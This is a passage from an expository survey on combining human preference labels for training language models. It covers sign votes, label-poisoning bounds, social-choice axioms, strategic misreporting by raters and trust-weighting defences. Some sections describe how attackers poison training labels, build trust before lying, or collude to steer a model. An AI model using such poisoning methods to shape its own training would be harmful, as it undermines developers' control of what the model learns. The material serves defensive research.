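Removing the gap completely requires noise that grows with the length of training, which slows training down. Halving the bound on the squared gradient takes 16 times as many rounds, versus four times for ordinary SGD. A fixed amount of noise may be enough in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with each machine holding only one or two of the ten digits. The plain vote got stuck where the true gradient was still large, and its accuracy was very poor. Adding noise helped, and so did computing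 each gradient on a random sample of the machine's data, which also adds noise.

The repair weakens the protection against attackers, as Chen and colleagues argued informally. In a large group split evenly among the three ideals, about 55% of the noisy votes at $x=3$ are correct. By the simple threshold, omniscient adversaries could reverse the result with about 8% of the votes.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, build the randomness into the vote. A participant with gradient $g$ votes plus with probability

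$$\frac{b+g}{2b},$$

where $b$ is at least as large as the largest honest gradient. The expected total of the votes is then the sum of the gradients divided by $b$, so a large enough group follows the mean. This is equivalent to adding noise spread evenly between $-b$ and $b$.

The number of attackers that this vote can tolerate has to stay below

$$\frac{\big|\sum_m g_m\big|}{b}.$$

If all honest gradients are equal, the limit on the number of attackers is the number of honest participants. Disagreement lowers the limit because opposing gradients cancel in the sum. With 100 honest participants at each of the three ideals, the limit is 57 attackers at $x=3$ and 16 at $x=4$, and it falls to zero at $x=13/3$.

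In Jin and colleagues' tests, 31 honest workers trained a network on handwritten digits. The attackers knew the honest average and sent the opposite signs. The table shows accuracy on test images:

| Attackers | Plain vote, 2 digits per worker | Stochastic vote, 2 digits | Plain vote, 4 digits | Stochastic vote, 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
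| 4 | 47.4% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |

The plain vote lost more accuracy from differences in workers' data than from two attackers. When each worker had examples of only one digit, it essentially failed even without attackers. The stochastic vote used the best possible $b$ for each parameter, which a real server wouldn't know.

Random signs are less useful with raters than with machines. They save bandwidth, but a developer who computes the raters' gradients already has the exact values. The developer could average them directly and cap each rater's contribution, without adding noise.

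### Giving each participant a model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, let each participant train their own model. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the distance between the participant's model and a shared one, added up over all parameters, keeps them close together. The shared model $x_0$ then moves by

$$x_0 \leftarrow x_0 - \eta\Big(\nabla f_0(x_0) + \lambda\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(x_0 - x_i)\Big),$$

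where $x_i$ is participant $i$'s model and $f_0$ is an optional penalty on the size of the parameters. Each participant can pull a parameter of the shared model with a strength of at most $\lambda$, whatever model they send.

In the three-person example without $f_0$, changing $\lambda$ moves the result from the median to the mean:

| $\lambda$ | Shared model settles at |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
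| 5 | 4 |
| 17/3 or more | 13/3 |

A larger $\lambda$ gives more influence to both honest outliers and liars. If the third ideal were a million, the results for 1, 3 and 5 would be the same. Li and colleagues' bound on the error caused by attackers grows with the square of $\lambda$ times their number.

One test of RSA used a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits and 20 workers, with each digit's data shared by two workers. The attackers all copied one honest worker's message. With eight attackers, data for four digits was missing, so the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that, while Krum, the coordinate-wise median and another kind of median all failed.

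The proof requires a loss shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. A developer would also need a separate model, or at least a separate adapter, for every rater.

### When plain averaging beats robust rules

If attackers can only change labels, plain averaging may be the best defence. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied workers who follow the training procedure honestly but hold data with false labels. These workers resemble raters more closely than the usual Byzantine participants do.

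Three quantities determine their result:

- $\delta$ is the share of poisoned workers.
- $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average.
- $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average.

Including the poisoned workers moves the average by at most $\delta A$. For instance, if 10% of workers are poisoned and each one's gradient is at most 2 away from the honest average, the average moves by at most 0.2. Robust rules limit the effect of very large gradients, but they also discard or shrink honest gradients that look unusual. How much harm this does depends on $\xi$.

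Peng and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the true gradient after long training. They prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ unless it knows which workers are poisoned. When honest workers differ so much that $A$ is at most on the order of $\xi$, averaging reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

The table gives the error bounds for that case. FABA is a rule that repeatedly removes the gradient furthest from the average. The last two columns leave out constant factors, so they show how each bound grows but can't be used to rank rules whose bounds are close.

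| Rule | Order of the error | At $\delta$ = 10% | At $\delta$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.01\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $0.56\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.02\,\xi^2$ | $9\,\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.1\,\xi^2$ | $0.3\,\xi^2$ |
| Best possible | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.01\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |

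Some of the hidden constants are large. For a model with many parameters, the trimmed mean's bound includes a factor of nine times the number of honest workers. The bounds for the robust rules are also upper bounds, and the rules might do better in practice, so the claim that they do worse than the mean depends partly on experiments.

In the experiments, one of ten workers was poisoned and reported each digit $b$ as $9-b$. The researchers controlled how unevenly the digits were spread among workers with a parameter called $\beta$, where a smaller value means less similar data. LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, groups similar gradients and discards the groups that look poisoned. For a small neural network, the accuracies were as follows:

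| Data | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly similar, $\beta=5$ | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Different, $\beta=0.1$ | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Very different, $\beta=0.01$ | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| Very different, no labels flipped | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

The mean was the most accurate on the least similar data because trimming discarded information from honest raters. Even without any false labels, the trimmed mean lost 14 percentage points on that data (last row).

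The result reverses on more similar data. At $\beta=0.1$ the mean was 11 points worse than LFighter and FABA, though at $\beta=5$ the differences were tiny. In another test, with a linear classifier and evenly shared data, the mean was also clearly less accurate than the robust rules. Some disagreement among raters is therefore not enough reason for a developer to choose averaging.

### How well preference labels fit the theorem

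Raters who only supply labels fit the assumption that each poisoned gradient stays within a limited distance. This distance has a fixed limit in log-linear DPO. It has no fixed limit in a neural network, though Peng and colleagues found that it stayed bounded in their image models.

The theorem also requires honest raters to differ about as much as attackers do. This can easily happen on a single comparison. Suppose honest raters split 60–40 and the model starts with no preference. The honest gradients are $-0.5\,\nabla\Delta$ and $+0.5\,\nabla\Delta$, and their average is $-0.1\,\nabla\Delta$. An honest rater in the minority is $0.6\,\|\nabla\Delta\|$ from the average, and so is an attacker who votes the same way. But if honest raters all agree, $\xi$ is zero and $A$ isn't, and a majority vote removes the attack entirely as long as attackers are a minority.

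Over many comparisons, an attacker who flips every label will usually be further from the average than a rater who disagrees with the others on a few topics. A dataset about facts and basic safety is therefore less likely to meet the condition than one about tone or politics.

Other parts of the setting fit preference learning less well. Each worker holds the same number of examples, so a developer would need to give each rater equal weight or limit how many comparisons they submit. In the digit tests, workers differed mainly in which images they held, and every image had a correct label, whereas honest raters can give opposite labels to the same pair. Like the theorems for sign votes, this theorem gives no assurance against backdoors.

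When each worker held data for only one digit, averaging did best among the rules Peng and colleagues compared. They didn't test a sign vote, but Jin and colleagues' plain sign vote failed on the same kind of data, so a sign vote would probably have lost to averaging in that test. Nobody appears to have made the comparison with preference labels.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

So far, the target has been the lowest average loss on honest data. When raters have different values, a developer must also decide whether that is the right target.

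Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty would each gain 1 unit of benefit from getting A instead of B, and the other forty would each gain 5 units from getting B instead of A. The majority chooses A, but B produces more total benefit, 200 units against 60. With this 60–40 split, B has the larger total whenever the minority's preference is more than 1.5 times as strong as the majority's.

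Averaging the labels doesn't solve this, because they record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. If everyone reports their preference accurately, A gets 60% of the labels, and ordinary training also ranks A first.

Inconsistency in the labels can reveal some of this information. If these people follow the Bradley–Terry model, those with a weak preference choose A 73% of the time, while those with a strong one choose B 99% of the time. A now gets only 44% of the labels, so B wins under both a label vote and ordinary training. But if a sign vote first combines 25 such comparisons from each person, nearly all of the sixty vote for A, and A wins about 60–40. Combining comparisons removes honest mistakes, but here it also removes the only evidence that the majority's preference was weak.

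Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

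A developer could ask for numerical scores instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such scores by least squares recovers the average benefit. This approach requires everyone to use the same scale, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

### What majority consistency secures and costs

When there are more than two answers, ordinary training and majority voting can rank them differently even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the comparisons cover all pairs equally, a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited flexibility ranks answers by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers.

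Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda count, leaving out itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

A beats both rivals by majority, but B has the highest Borda count. The 40% rank A last, which Borda count treats as stronger opposition. The result also depends on which answers are in the dataset, because A would win without C. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites 2025 work that reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to reduce a related problem, the effect of near-copies of an answer.

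Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two standards from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions:

- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking that the model can represent, the model must learn that ranking.
- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must rank it higher.

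The first standard stops a minority from overturning a coherent set of majority choices. It requires nothing when majority choices form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel.

Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features can fail both standards when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or other common losses. In a 2026 discussion of these results, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* calls the failure on unanimous preferences surprising and notes that a later paper also found it. A more flexible model avoids that failure, since Borda count always respects unanimity.

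Training on majority labels can achieve majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that any such linear method must sometimes violate a unanimous preference. This happens because a 51–49 result and a 100–0 result become the same label, so a model that can't fit every label may fail to fit the unanimous one.

The following example shows how this can happen and how a sign vote can fail in the same way. Three raters judge answers that may contain jokes, quotations and diagrams. Each rater gains 3 from one of these features and loses 1 from each of the other two. All three raters therefore prefer an answer with all three features to one with none, by a margin of $3-1-1=1$.

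Each rater judges that pair once, plus two pairs for each feature in which only one answer has it. With all weights starting at zero, the gradients are:

| Rater | Jokes | Quotations | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, likes jokes | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2, likes quotations | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3, likes diagrams | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Sign vote | plus, 2–1 | plus, 2–1 | plus, 2–1 |

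Averaging raises all three weights, so the model ranks everyone's preferred answer first. The sign vote lowers all three weights until each settles at about −0.43, which puts that answer 1.3 points behind. A model trained on the majority labels also ranks it second.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both standards. It allows only rankings that respect unanimous preferences and that a weighted sum of features can produce. It then fills the ranking from the top down, giving each place to the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that can take that place. The rule would be hard to apply to real preference data, because most pairs of answers are never compared.

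### Telling dissent from attack

All these rules treat a label the same way regardless of who gave it or why. Datar and colleagues proved that votes alone can't identify the honest side when attackers make up half of the voters. Peng and colleagues used a similar argument to prove their lower bound for much smaller attacks.

Suppose nine of ten raters prefer a cautious style and one prefers a blunt style. The tenth rater may be the only attacker, in which case the honest raters all prefer the cautious style. Or the tenth may be honest and one of the nine an attacker, in which case one in nine honest raters prefers the blunt style. The developer receives the same labels in both cases, so any method that uses only those labels produces the same model, which must be at least slightly wrong in one of them.

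The possible error is small when few raters are attackers, but collecting more labels from the same raters won't remove it. Majority voting can override a sincere minority, but giving that minority more weight gives the same weight to attackers who imitate it.

A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the labels, such as verified identities or trust scores based on questions with known answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest checking whether a participant's preferences would change the model's behaviour on prompts where the developer knows the safe answer. This could catch someone who promotes dangerous medical advice without excluding everyone who distrusts doctors. They also suggest setting a limit on how far honest preferences can differ from a shared starting point, and excluding participants who exceed it. Someone has to choose that limit without being able to tell from the labels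 where sincere disagreement ends.

### Majority, average or separate models

The case for majority rule is strongest when disagreement comes from mistakes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a short summary of the work with Ge, distinguishes noisy judgments of a shared truth from legitimate differences in values. If raters are checking whether code works or a source supports a claim, the minority is usually wrong, and adding independent honest raters makes the majority more reliable. Majority rule also limits attackers' influence without requiring the developer to identify them. On questions of value, however, the same 51% of raters can win every time, so the minority gains nothing by taking part.

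Averaging gives a minority influence in proportion to the labels it provides. It is also close to the best method when attackers can only flip labels and honest raters differ greatly. But the next stage of training may not preserve this proportion. Suppose a reward model learns that 60% of people prefer A to B, and the language model starts out equally likely to give either. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$ would then make A about 58 times as likely as B, so users would get A 98% of the time. With $\beta=1$, they would get it 60% of the time. Averaging the labels therefore doesn't ensure that the finished model serves both groups.

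Jiang and colleagues point out that opposite preferences can produce gradients that cancel, leaving a shared model that suits neither group. To avoid this, they propose personal adapters, mixtures of models, or one model that users can steer. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot could then show the information to students who need it without showing it to everyone.

This requires the developer to know which group a user belongs to and have enough data for each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can help find where separation might be useful, even when the dataset doesn't identify raters. It learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range can indicate hidden disagreement. In their tests, it detected the conflict between labels that rewarded helpfulness and those that rewarded refusing harmful requests.

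Separation also makes small groups easier to take over. Twenty attackers among 1,000 raters are 2%, but if they join a group with 40 honest members, they become a third of it. When honest members are right 75% of the time, a third is enough to reach the limit for omniscient adversaries. A developer could keep basic safety rules outside the groups' control, although Jiang and colleagues list as an open question how to enforce such rules across personal adapters.

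## Raters who misreport to gain influence

The limits on adversaries in earlier sections take the number of liars as given, but the training method can affect that number by changing whether raters gain from lying. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. This removes a motive for lying, but an attacker who wants harmful answers can still vote for them honestly.

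### Exaggeration with three raters

Suppose three raters choose how formal a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideals are 2, 5 and 9. The table shows what the third rater can achieve if the other two are honest.

| Third rater reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 5.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 20, if the scale allows it | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4 |

Averaging raters' scores gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the scale has no limits, a single rater can move the mean to exactly the value they want. If it has limits, they can still give the most extreme score allowed, as Hao and Duan point out in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024).

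If the rater whose ideal is 9 reports any number above 5, the median stays at 5, and a report below 5 moves it further from 9. The rater whose ideal is 5 already has the result they want. So nobody gains by lying if each rater prefers results closer to their ideal. The raters in Hao and Duan's paper instead want their own report to be chosen. The median isn't strategyproof under that assumption, because everyone tries to report the number they expect the others to report.

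A majority vote between two answers also gives raters no reason to lie, because a false vote either has no effect or helps the answer the rater likes less.

### Why a trained model is different

These arguments assume that a report affects only one number or one choice. In preference learning, each label changes many parameters, which the model uses on many prompts. A rater can therefore lie about a comparison they don't care about to influence the model's behavior on prompts they do care about.

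Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two features, such as detail and jokes. The first rater values only detail and the second only jokes. The model chooses the answer with the highest total benefit according to the raters' reports.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail, jokes | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0 |
| First rater's true benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true benefit | 0.5 | 0 |
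| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater claims to dislike jokes | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When the raters report honestly, the model chooses A. If the first rater claims to dislike jokes as much as they like detail, A appears to give them no benefit. The model then chooses B, which raises that rater's true benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

The first rater doesn't have to lie about A and B, because they prefer B. They lie on comparisons where the answers differ only in jokes. An honest rater with no preference would choose at random there, but this one labels against the jokes.

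The example shows that Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises a cautious estimate of the total benefit, isn't strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same two answers, with a slightly different second rater, to show that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof either. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the benefit of whoever benefits least, so a rater can gain by pretending to be worse off.

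A single liar can do great damage in the worst case. Suppose ten honest raters each gain 0.1 from answer A, while an eleventh gains almost nothing from either answer but slightly prefers B. If the eleventh claims to gain just over 1 from B, the method chooses B and nearly all the benefit is lost. The lie succeeds because the honest raters' preferences are weak compared with the strongest preference the method lets anyone report.

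*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training on pooled labels rewards a simpler lie, exaggerating a preference. Suppose ten raters label one pair equally often, and one of them mildly prefers A, choosing it 73% of the time. If that rater chooses A every time instead, the overall share of labels for A rises by 2.7 percentage points. The model learns that share, so exaggerating helps the rater regardless of how the others label.

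It is debatable whether this is lying, since a rater who thinks harder about each label may also become more consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as labelling according to false preferences, partly to distinguish it from raters correcting their own random errors.

### Voting on each choice separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting can restore strategyproofness if each vote affects only one choice. Their method estimates each rater's preferences and works out which answer the rater would favour in every two-way choice the model will face. It then settles each choice by a simple majority vote, or by any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never hurts it. Finally, it finds a single model that gives every rater the same average benefit as those votes would.

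Because a rater's vote on one choice doesn't affect the others, the rater does best by voting honestly on every choice. This holds even if raters don't know how much weight their votes carry, as long as their own reports can't change that weight.

The proof assumes that each rater's benefit is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can predict which choices the model will face. If training also changes the model's internal features, as it usually does in a large language model, the guarantee is only approximate. The proof also considers choices between two answers, while a chatbot chooses among an enormous number.

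With three or more answers, requiring strategyproofness can greatly reduce the total benefit to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total. Suppose each of ten raters gains 1 from a different favourite answer, 0.99 from a compromise that everyone shares, and almost nothing from the rest. The compromise gives a total of 9.9, while each favourite gives about 1.

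If a method chose the compromise, a rater could make their own favourite win by hiding how much they like the compromise. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting and its extension to random rules. These show that a strategyproof rule must follow one rater, choose between two answers fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds, and none of these reliably chooses the compromise.

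Following a randomly chosen rater each time can do much better in practice than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated this rule with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment. The rule lost a limited share of the best possible total benefit, because the data didn't contain the extreme conflicts that cause the worst losses.

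### Taking the median of rater models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that a model can vary the amount of each feature independently, within fixed limits, so that adding detail, for example, never requires cutting jokes. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first finds the feature weights that best explain each rater's labels, called the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because other weights may fit the labels almost as well, the algorithm considers every median they allow and chooses the model whose worst score across these medians is highest.

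The algorithm would be strategyproof if it had every rater's exact weights. A model that can vary each feature independently should include as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the others. Only the sign of the median matters, so with an odd number of raters and no zero weights, the algorithm would be equivalent to a separate majority vote on each feature, and raters would have no reason to lie.

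This argument breaks down when features compete. Suppose three raters face the earlier choice between A and B:

| | Weights if all are honest (detail, jokes) | Weights if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | (3, 1) | (3, 0.2) |
| Second rater | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Third rater | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Median | (1, 1) | (1, 0.2) |
| Model chooses | A | B |

The lie raises the first rater's true benefit from 2 to 2.25. They can't raise the median weight on detail, so they lower the median weight on jokes.

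However, the same model also answers other prompts. Suppose one offers a choice between one unit of jokes and 0.3 units of detail. With the honest median, the model chooses the jokes, which are worth 1 to the first rater, but with the false one it chooses the detail, worth 0.9. By lying, the rater gains 0.25 on each prompt of the first kind and loses 0.1 on each of the second, so the lie backfires if the second kind is more than 2.5 times as common.

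Even when features don't compete, the algorithm has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels. An error can give a median the wrong sign, which may create a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The term $\kappa_i$ is smaller when rater $i$'s comparisons cover more of the ways a model could behave. They have to cover bad models as well as good ones, because a liar might be trying to produce a bad one.

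Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater. The constant is also large, and includes a factor of about 22 if scores can range from −3 to 3. For Community Alignment's median rater, who made 67 comparisons, the bound is above 10 with 15 features and $\kappa_i=1$. No lie could gain more than 6, so the theorem would guarantee nothing in this case. The true incentive to lie might still be small, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that measure it.

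They also conclude that the model approaches the highest total benefit as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. The proof in their preprint relies on the median of many raters' weights approaching the mean, which doesn't happen when disagreement is lopsided.

No such theorem exists for a sign vote over gradients. In a neural network, the effect of one parameter on the model's answers depends on the other parameters, so a rater may benefit from losing the vote on some parameters.

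### The geometric median

Another way to combine raters' models is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. In higher dimensions, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median because it is computed from all the coordinates together.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the geometric median as a tug of war in which every rater pulls with the same force, regardless of their distance from the result. Even a colluding minority can't move the result wherever it likes.

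Raters can still gain by lying. Suppose one rater reports the point (0, 0), another reports a point extremely far to the right, and a third wants the result as close as possible to (0, 2).

| Third rater reports | Geometric median | Distance from (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), honest | (0.58, 1.00) | 1.15 |
| (0, 3), exaggerated | (0.87, 1.50) | 1.00 |

The third rater can't pull harder, but they can change the direction of their pull by reporting a different point. This reduces their distance from the result by 13%.

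El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the relative gain has no upper limit in the worst case. The largest gains should be rare, because they arise when the other raters' reports fall almost on a line and the liar's ideal is in a very particular place. When many raters report independently, the relative gain usually has a limit that depends on how their reports are distributed. Each rater's influence also shrinks as the number of raters grows, so even a large relative gain may change the model very little.

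Strategic voting could also reinforce itself. In the worst case, the liar gains by reporting a point closer to the line on which the others disagree most. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised, and other differences in preference have less and less effect.

The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem for a rater who wants every parameter as close as possible to their ideal, because it takes a separate one-dimensional median for each parameter. But raters probably care more about a model's answers than its parameters, and in the example with detail and jokes they could gain by lying about one feature.

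### Weighting raters by their past accuracy

Some raters may care less about the model than about their pay or influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a platform that gives more weight to accurate raters. Each rater reports a probability that the first of two responses is correct. The platform later learns the answer, from traffic sensors for example, and updates the rater's weight:

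$$w \leftarrow w\,(1-\alpha\,\bar e),$$

where $\bar e$ is the rater's average squared error in that round and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. (In this formula, $\alpha$ isn't the share of adversaries.)

A poorly chosen weighting rule can reward raters for misreporting. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for a larger error of at most 0.5, and a weight of 0 otherwise. A rater who is 60% sure gets an expected weight of 0.3 by reporting 60%, but 0.6 by reporting 80%.

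Squared error fixes this. If the rater believes the probability is $q$ but reports $r$, the expected squared error is

$$(r-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $r=q$. In the example, reporting 60% gives an expected error of 0.24, and reporting 80% gives 0.28.

Two common alternatives lack this property. Hedge reduces weights exponentially as errors grow, which can encourage raters to exaggerate. With a learning rate of 1, a rater who is 60% sure maximizes their expected weight after one round by reporting about 68%. Other methods estimate the right answers from the raters' own reports and reward agreement with that estimate, so a rater can gain weight by reporting what they expect the majority to say.

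Hao and Duan also prove that their method learns which raters to rely on. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ raters, its total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With five raters and 500 rounds, the average excess is at most 0.12 per round. In a simulation of this size, the most accurate rater ended up with over 90% of the weight. On a weekly schedule, which they suggest, 500 rounds would take almost ten years.

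Giving one rater that much weight creates a new risk. Under the simulation's settings, a rater who got every answer completely wrong in one round would lose only about 5% of their weight. An attacker could therefore answer honestly for a long time and then lie when it mattered. The proof doesn't cover this, because it assumes that raters want weight for its own sake and not as a way to change the model.

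It also measures influence by a rater's own weight, although the platform uses each rater's share of the total weight. A rater who wants a larger share can gain slightly by lying. Suppose two raters have equal weight, $\alpha$ is 0.4, and the first is certain that the first response is correct. If the second is 60% sure that it is, the second maximises their expected share by reporting about 59%.

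The method tolerates some mistakes in the platform's answers. If 10% of them are wrong, a rater who is 90% sure does best by reporting 82%, and Hao and Duan prove that the gap between a rater's belief and best report never exceeds the error rate. But the method needs answers to check reports against, so it wouldn't help with questions of tone or taste. Hao and Duan tested it by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to detect whether a radio channel was busy.

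Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction methods, which can reward truthful opinions even when nobody knows the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and a bonus may mean little to someone who wants to change a widely used model.

### Do raters know enough to lie well?

Most paid raters don't know how the developer will combine their labels, and they can't see anyone else's. In the example with detail and jokes, the first rater would have to know the other raters' weights and the answers the model will choose between to be sure of gaining by misreporting. A wrong guess could leave them worse off. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that finding the best lie takes effort and risks getting caught, so a small gain may not be worth it.

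Paid raters probably have more reason to appear accurate or well qualified. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claimed experience or equipment to get better-paid work. A rater with this motive may give the answer they expect most others to give, or copy one from an AI assistant, without caring what the model learns.

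But raters can sometimes gain from misreporting even if they know little. Under ordinary training, a rater gains by always labelling for the side they prefer, whatever the other raters do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Chatbot users also have a more direct interest in the model's behaviour than contractors do, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on raters' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals.

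Organised groups, such as companies or political campaigns, are a more serious concern because they can share the effort of working out the method and compare the model before and after an update to see which labels had an effect. Simulated attackers on Chatbot Arena got much of the information they needed from its public rankings.

Groups can also use lies that wouldn't help one person acting alone. For a single number, the median resists groups too, because no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. Majority voting on several choices doesn't have this protection. Suppose three raters vote on two changes to a model:

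| | Benefit from change 1 | Benefit from change 2 | Benefit from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Second rater | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Third rater | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Honest vote | fails, 2–1 | fails, 2–1 | |

If the first two raters agree to vote for both changes, both pass. Each of them gains 2, but the third loses 8.

Each partner would gain more by breaking the deal. If the first rater votes against change 2, only change 1 passes and that rater gains 3. Strangers would therefore find such a deal hard to keep, but a campaign that could see its members' labels could enforce it. Assigning comparisons at random would make trades harder to arrange, because members would rarely receive the comparisons they had agreed to trade.

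## Defences that use more than a vote

A majority vote uses only the number of participants who favour each side. Researchers have also built defences that use raters' track records, patterns that false labels can leave in the data, differences in how much damage each comparison could do, and a few answers that the developer checks itself. Each of these defences adds an assumption, and an attacker who violates that assumption can make the defence useless or even harmful.

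### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a rater

A rater who is wrong 75% of the time is as useful as one who is right 75% of the time, if the developer knows which is which. Suppose a panel has three honest raters with 75% accuracy and two blind inverters of the same ability. A majority vote gets 62% of comparisons right. If the developer first reverses the inverters' labels, the vote gets 90% right.

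Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method called TriTrust on this idea. It trains one reward model for everyone and learns a trust value $t_k$ for each rater $k$. The probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(t_k\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big).$$

If the first response scores 2 points higher than the second, a rater with a trust value of 1 should choose it 88% of the time, a rater with a value of 0 50% of the time, and a rater with a value of −1 12% of the time. During training, raters who agree with the reward model gain trust, and those who answer at random drift towards zero. Raters who consistently disagree end up with negative values, and the model then treats their labels as reversed. Like Byzantine Spectral Ranking, TriTrust learns from a rater's answers to many questions, but the raters don't have to judge the same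 comparisons.

The labels can't show which way round the answer is. Reversing every reward and every trust value gives exactly the same probabilities, so a model that has everything backwards fits the data just as well. TriTrust deals with this by starting all rewards at zero and all raters at equal trust. The first update then weights everyone equally, and the larger camp sets the direction. In 200 simulated runs of each mixture, the method found the correct direction this often:

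| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, TriTrust was right in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered inverted ones. It did no better than chance when the two groups were equal in size, and it learned the inverted reward when inverted raters outnumbered reliable ones. Raters who answered at random made little difference except when the two groups were nearly equal.

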